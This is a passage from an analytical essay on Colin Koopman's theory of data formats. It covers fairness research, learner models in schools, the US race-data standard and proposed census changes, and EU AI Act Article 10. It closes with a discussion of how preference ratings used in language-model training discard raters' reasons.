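Fairness researchers could reply that Koopman's point is already basic to their field. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used predicted medical costs as a measure of each patient's need. Because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the software gave healthier white patients the same scores as sicker Black patients. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The fault lay in what the designers had chosen to record as "need", the kind of choice Koopman wants people to examine.

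Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach generalized the point in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). Nobody can directly observe things like a person's risk of reoffending, so designers infer them from what they can record, and many harms come from a mismatch between what designers want to measure and what they record. Wallach and others extended this approach in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025). They want evaluators to define a contested concept before choosing how to measure it, so that others can dispute the definition separately from the test.

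Research on algorithmic fairness has also addressed structural disadvantage. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Ben Green argued that researchers should stop treating the conflict between mathematical measures of fairness as the whole problem. He wanted them to ask which social hierarchies produced the difference between groups, and whether reforms outside the algorithm could reduce it or make the decision less harmful. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Angelina Wang and colleagues criticized their own field for equating fairness with ignoring group differences. They tested ten language models on cases in which treating groups differently is correct, such as the American military draft, which applies only to men, and found that existing methods of reducing bias could make the models perform worse on these cases.

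The reply largely rebuts Koopman's charge if the charge is meant to describe the research. Several of these works appeared before his 2023 interview. The charge is fairer when applied to an audit that only compares two approval rates, which a company has an obvious reason to prefer because it is cheaper.

One difference remains even if the best fairness research becomes normal practice. Studies of measurement mostly test whether a record captures what it is supposed to, while Koopman also asks what relations the record creates between people. Even accurate percentile scores rank the children in a class against each other, which may or may not be a good way to treat them. *Data Equals* examines this question through software for schools.

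### Format anatomy and learner models

Koopman calls his method for examining formats "format anatomy". Judging from his article on Galton and Du Bois, an investigator looks at which fields a system has, which answers it permits, and whether an innocent-looking field stands in for a politically charged one, as when Galton used birthplace and residence as partial indications of race. The investigator can also ask whether the instrument that produces the data is itself biased, as Du Bois argued in 1920 about intelligence tests.

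The book applies the method to learner models, the student records behind personalized-learning software. A typical model reduces a student's past work to a list of numbers, which the software uses to choose the next exercise. The details here come from Botes's review, which gives the wrong publisher and subtitle but describes an argument that fits the book's chapter titles. According to Botes, Koopman starts with the choice of characteristics to record. Some systems still classify students by "learning style", such as visual or auditory, although psychologists have found little evidence that matching lessons to these styles helps anyone learn.

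Koopman mainly criticizes what he calls discretization, the assumption that each student is a separate unit with his or her own properties. This assumption is built into the database before the software recommends anything. If two students solve a problem together, and one gets it only because the other explains it well, the system may record two correct answers. The database has no place to record the explanation, which was arguably the best learning that took place. Researchers in the field tend to consider individual treatment a strength. Böck, Ochs and colleagues (2025) begin their systematic review, *Learner models*, by stating that learning is most effective when it considers who people are as individuals.

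Separation can also feed inequality. As Botes summarizes the argument, systems that rely on grades, test scores and activity logs give students different opportunities, and the unequal results then return to the system as evidence about who the students are. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a program starts with an estimate *p* of the chance that a student knows a skill, based on last year's grades. It assumes that students who know the skill answer correctly 90 percent of the time, and that the rest guess correctly 20 percent of the time. After a correct answer, the new estimate is

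0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)).

One correct answer raises the program's estimate to about 87 percent for a student who starts at 60 percent, but to only 53 percent for a student who starts at 20. If the program moves students on at 85 percent, the first student needs one correct answer and the second needs three, even if both know the skill equally well. The delay is small, and the program corrects its estimate if the second student keeps answering. But the delay becomes serious when it is repeated across hundreds of skills, or when the program sets next year's starting estimate by how far each student got. Earlier grades are informative, so ignoring them could leave some students with work they cannot do. A designer could reduce the harm by giving those grades less weight or by testing every student afresh.

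Koopman's alternative still lets schools use data. Botes calls these data "synechistic", meaning that they record continuity and interaction between learners. Koopman borrows a distinction from the education researchers Alyssa Wise, Simon Knight and Simon Buckingham Shum between merely analyzing collaborative learning and using analytics to support it. Each record could then cover a group, a conversation or a shared task. In the classroom example, the system might record who explained what to whom and suggest that the two students swap roles next time.

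The approach could extend beyond this software. In *Reading Koopman's (2019) “How we became our data” as an invitation*, Jablonka applies Koopman's earlier book to school certificates and to the categories schools use to record students' backgrounds. Certificates are a harder case for collaboration, because an employer or university usually wants to know what one applicant can do. A group record would not show this, and it could let students who did little share the credit.

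### Botes's objections

Koopman lists panels on *Data Equals* at three academic conferences in March and April 2026. Botes's mostly admiring review followed in July. Botes thinks the book draws a sharper contrast between "technologies of separation" and "technologies of collaboration" than exists in schools. Many classrooms need both individual support and shared work, and the book does little to describe the compromises between them. A student who reads poorly may need private practice before joining a group as an equal, so separation can sometimes serve democratic equality. Koopman's standard allows for this because it concerns how people stand toward one another, and working alone for an hour does not place one student above another.

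Botes's more damaging objection is that the book calls for more equal forms of data but gives no practical criteria for building or judging them. Botes asks how one would tell an egalitarian collaborative system from a platform that just relabels familiar surveillance as participatory. The system that records who explained what to whom would have to monitor students' conversations, and a teacher could easily use its records to rank students by how helpful they are. Fairness measures are narrow, but two auditors with the same data can calculate an approval rate and agree on it, while they have no comparable way to agree on whether students stand as equals.

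## Who should decide how people are recorded, and what would that mean for AI regulation?

Even if experts have no agreed test for whether a format treats people as equals, somebody has to decide which formats to use. Many democratic theorists would leave that decision to public discussion, but Koopman argued in his 2019 book that discussion alone is not enough.

### Can citizens debate a format?

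Deliberative democrats hold that political decisions should come from free and reasoned discussion among citizens. Koopman discusses Habermas and Dewey, who both put communication at the centre of democracy. He objects that people can only discuss information that already exists in some format. Suppose residents had met in 1938 to debate whether the FHA rated their neighbourhood too low. Even if everyone had spoken freely and honestly, they would have been arguing about a rating that treated Black neighbours as a defect.

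Habermas's theory gives grounds to condemn a format that distorts discussion, for instance by keeping facts from some participants. Koopman answers that information can circulate freely and still do harm. He gives the example of identity theft. A thief who uses someone's Social Security number does not interfere with anybody's arguments, and better arguments would not stop the thief.

This shows that good discussion is not enough, but it doesn't rule out citizens discussing formats. The residents could have asked why the valuation form considered race at all. They would have needed other records to make their case, such as who had repaid their loans, but they would not have had to question every format at once. Koopman seems to accept this, since he said in *Your Data Is Diminishing Your Freedom* that the public could debate whether a database should store people's race.

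A more practical difficulty is that people rarely notice a format until it fails them. In *Public Utility for What?*, a 2026 article on the data behind AI, Cohen describes the same problem with infrastructure of all kinds. People stop noticing it once they are used to it, and discover how much they depend on it only when it breaks down.

Forestal largely agrees with Koopman's criticism of deliberation, and notes that the political theorist Iris Marion Young and others had already criticized deliberation as restrictive. But she thinks democracy is also what Dewey called a "way of life", made up of shared habits and attitudes. Formats depend on these habits. Volunteers, many of them women, helped to register births, people chose to test their own personalities, and aspiring estate agents learned racial appraisal from manuals. Yet Koopman's 2019 book mainly criticizes designers, in places such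 as engineering firms, code studios and "somebody's mom's garage". Forestal wants similar scrutiny of the people who use formats every day. University departments, for example, evaluate students and job applicants on forms they probably did not design.

Replying in the same symposium as Smith and colleagues, Koopman conceded that resistance was the least developed part of his book and agreed that widespread complicity was the greatest challenge. He keeps Dewey's method of studying democracy through habits, bodies and values as well as words, but drops Dewey's faith in democratic communication as "a cure for all ills". He also argued that formats let ordinary people take part in the politics of data, because someone who could not rewrite an algorithm can still say how to improve a gender menu.

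That is true of a menu on a screen, but less so of a record that somebody else fills in. Enumerators completed Box N themselves, and students do not normally see the numbers in a learner model. Knowing what a better form would look like also does not give anyone the power to introduce it. Koopman admitted that his argument shows only that change is possible. The university department in Forestal's example can often rewrite its own forms, but a clerk who rejects an official one may lose their job.

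### Law, redesign and education

*Data Equals* sets out a fuller programme that combines legal regulation, technical redesign and education. Botes reports that Koopman thinks the law actively protects the largest technology companies, through immunities, broad trade secrecy, weak enforcement of competition law and poor oversight of product safety. Koopman therefore rejects the common view that technology companies operate in a space without law.

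Trade secrecy can prevent outsiders from inspecting a company's records, weak competition leaves people who dislike a form with no alternative, and immunity reduces the consequences companies face for their mistakes. If Koopman is right, legislators could achieve a good deal by removing these protections, without inventing a new branch of law for data.

Education would prepare people to notice the assumptions that need redesigning. Koopman told Eugene Weekly (2020) that erasing the databases would not fix injustice, and called instead for more ethical databases and fuller audits. Audits depend on all three parts of his programme, since an auditor needs legal access to the records, some training in what to look for, and a workable alternative to recommend.

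### Are data systems like medicines?

Koopman thinks ordinary government agencies can regulate data technology. In the 2023 interview, he said that industrialized democracies had a decent record of regulating highly specialized technologies, and gave the example of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. He saw nothing about data technology that "breaks the model of administrative state governance". The comparison is a good answer to the idea that data systems are too complicated for democratic control, because a regulator can protect patients who don't understand chemistry.

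The FDA approves a drug for a stated use after the manufacturer has shown that it is safe and effective for that use, though doctors may prescribe it for others. In his own example of data regulation, Koopman likewise suggested that rules on gender data might differ between schools, universities and medical settings. A hospital may need to know a patient's sex to interpret a blood test, while a school probably does not need to know a student's sex to run homework software.

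A general-purpose AI model has no stated use. The same model can draft a letter, screen job applicants and discuss a patient's symptoms, and its developer cannot run a trial for every task customers may think of. Regulators could instead approve specific products built on the model, such as a hiring tool. But the company selling the tool may know little about how the developer chose and labelled the training data, so both the company and the regulator could overlook those decisions.

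Other parts of drug regulation would transfer more easily to AI. Inspectors check factories whatever the drugs are for, and manufacturers must report serious side effects after a drug goes on sale. Regulators could similarly inspect how a developer records and labels data, and require reports of harm. In the University of Oregon's *A UO philosopher talks about AI and how data affects your life*, Koopman compares AI to early cars, which shared dirt roads with horses and buggies before anyone was directing traffic. This comparison may suit general-purpose models better, because governments test vehicles, license drivers and set speed limits without approving each journey.

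Drug trials also have outcomes that doctors broadly agree on, such as whether patients survive. Data equality has no such outcome because, as Botes objected, Koopman gives no practical criteria for it. An agency could measure how many people abandon a form, but whether the form should record race is partly a political question. Forestal argues that infopower is a democratic problem that needs democratic solutions, which counts against leaving that question to experts.

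### Race on American forms

Two existing rules show what regulating formats involves. Applying Koopman's programme to them extends his argument, and he might judge them differently.

One is the American standard for recording race and ethnicity, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised in March 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), the standard is meant to make federal data comparable and consistent. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* explains that people of Hispanic, Middle Eastern or North African origin regularly ticked "some other race" under the old version, so researchers could not tell how policies affected these groups.

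The new standard replaces separate questions on race and ethnicity with a single question that lets people select every category that applies. It also separates "Middle Eastern or North African" from "White", which brings the number of main categories to seven. These allow 127 combinations, compared with the three codes on the 1935 property survey. OMB's *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* describes the categories as socio-political constructs and rules out using them to decide who is eligible for a federal programme. The FHA, by contrast, made race a factor in its valuations.

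The revision was also unusually public. Mondaq's *OMB Announces New Agency Standards* reports that a working group of career staff from 35 agencies received more than 20,000 comments, held 94 listening sessions and hosted three virtual town halls. Citizens can evidently debate a format in some detail. But officials had already drafted the proposal, including the single question and the new category, before the public commented on it, so the number of comments does not show how much influence the public had.

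Agencies have been slow to adopt the result. OMB has extended their deadline from March to September 2029, according to the law firm Ogletree, and the Census Bureau has shelved its plan to use the new categories. The Bureau has since proposed a new rule, which the Census Project's *Census Bureau Announces Sweeping Changes to Decennial Census* (2026) dates to September 9, 2026. Wang (2026) reported for NPR, in *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*, that the rule would stop the census from asking about race and exclude millions of residents from the count. In November, dropping the question was still a proposal.

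Grossi (2026), in *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*, describes what equality monitoring could lose. Paul Starr warns that health statistics depend on the census for the size of each group. If 500 people in a group die of a disease, officials can't say how dangerous it is for that group without knowing whether the group has 100,000 members or a million. Another proposal would end employers' reports on the race and sex of about 50 million workers. Brookings' *The Trump administration wants to eliminate census questions on race* argues that Native Americans would lose rights and funding if the census questions were removed.

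The 2024 standard does not prevent any of this, because it governs how agencies ask about race and does not require them to ask. Koopman's theory does not settle the matter either, since his history of redlining shows how officials can use a race field to exclude people, and his work on Du Bois shows that people can also use one to prove exclusion. Removing racial categories from the census would not stop discrimination and would make it harder to prove, though someone who thinks the categories divide people might still welcome the change. Supporters of data equality therefore have a strong reason to keep the question and restrict how officials use the answers.

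### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

The other rule is Article 10 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including many that companies and public bodies use for hiring, credit scoring and school admissions. Developers who train these systems must examine their design choices, where the training data came from and how people labelled them. They must also state what they assume the data measure, and look for gaps and likely biases. An investigator doing format anatomy would ask for much the same information.

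Article 10 therefore fills part of the gap Koopman complained about in 2019. Cohen still thinks AI governance in America and Europe focuses on models and their uses and neglects the datasets behind them. Article 10 is a partial exception that applies only to high-risk systems. It covers the data used to train and test a system more directly than the forms people later fill in, and it gives those people no vote on the categories.

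It also shows that equality and privacy can require opposite things. Suppose a bank wants to check whether its credit model wrongly rejects applicants from one ethnic minority more often than other applicants. It cannot compare the error rates without knowing or estimating the applicants' ethnicity. European data protection law normally restricts the use of such information, and a bank that followed the reasoning in *Mousse* would hesitate to ask for it on a loan form.

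Article 10 lets developers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be good enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

These are sensible precautions, but they can work against equality. If the bank deletes the ethnicity data after its own check, a later investigator may be unable to repeat the check. A trusted public body could hold the data instead, though a breach there might expose far more people. American officials face a similar choice. The Federal Register (2024) allows agencies to skip the more detailed racial categories if the added burden or privacy risk outweighs the benefit.

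The Act's duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. It also proposed letting developers of other AI systems use sensitive data to correct bias.

### Do language models have formats?

Koopman has said little about generative AI. He devotes the AI chapters of *Data Equals* to personalized learning, and his best-documented remarks on chatbots also concern teaching. In 2023, the University of Oregon's *UO experts to weigh in on the use of AI* reported that he was sceptical about using language models to teach writing. He thought they might become useful one day, but that adopting them just because they existed was "pretty thoughtless". He recommended assignments that made chatbots irrelevant, such as reflective writing and revisions. It is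 unclear from these sources whether his theory of formats applies to language models.

Developers train language models on huge amounts of ordinary text, which, unlike a form, has no fields or permitted answers. Computer scientists often call such data "unstructured". In *The Political Theory of Data*, Koopman rejects this label as misleading, because a computer cannot process anything without some structure. He prefers to speak of more and less structured data.

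He is right in the technical sense. Before training begins, software divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The same sentence often takes more tokens in one language than in another, and companies usually charge by the token, so this format can make customers pay more to use some languages. But a token vocabulary is a much weaker case of fastening than a birth certificate, because it does not classify anyone by race or gender.

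Cohen suggests another way that formats get into the models. Much of the text comes from online platforms that record people's behaviour to target advertising and personalize what they see. In her view, these platforms encourage particular kinds of content and styles of communication, which developers then use as training data. In the symposium on the 2019 book, Koopman similarly observed that a Facebook profile prompts its owner to fill in familiar categories such as race and gender, while a personal homepage does not. The influence on a language model is indirect, however, and neither writer measures it.

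Preference records, which many developers collect later in training, are a clearer example. A rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developer uses thousands of these choices to train a scoring system, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Each choice holds at most 1 bit of information by Shannon's measure, and the record need not include the rater's reason.

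Suppose the request is for a message to a grieving colleague. Answer A offers religious comfort and answer B does not. Out of 100 raters, 60 choose A and 40 choose B. A common scoring method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that a rater picks A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))),

where *r*_A and *r*_B are the scores of the two answers. The scores that best fit these choices differ by ln(60/40), or about 0.41, in favour of A.

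The recorded result would be the same whether all 100 raters were nearly indifferent, or 60 religious raters loved A and 40 secular raters found it offensive. If the developer trains the model to maximize the score, the model will tend to offer religious comfort to everyone who does not ask for something else.

Koopman's theory applies here mainly through his dependent argument, which is that algorithms rely on formats. No scoring method can recover a reason that nobody recorded. His independent argument fits less well because the record describes an answer, not the people who will read it. Those people have no entry in the database, but the choice between A and B still affects what the model writes to them.

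Developers could add fields for the rater's reason, strength of feeling or religion. These would help only if the scoring method used them, and recording each rater's religion would create the same privacy problem as the bank's ethnicity data. A simpler solution in this example is for the model to ask what the colleague believes. Asking would not work for every disagreement, since users cannot be expected to settle what a model should tell other people about vaccines or elections.

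The public has little say over these records. Raters fill in a form that someone else designed, and users normally don't see it. General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside Article 10 of the AI Act. The Act does require developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary can leave out the options raters were given and whether they could explain their choices. Americans could submit 20,000 comments on the race question because the government had published the form.
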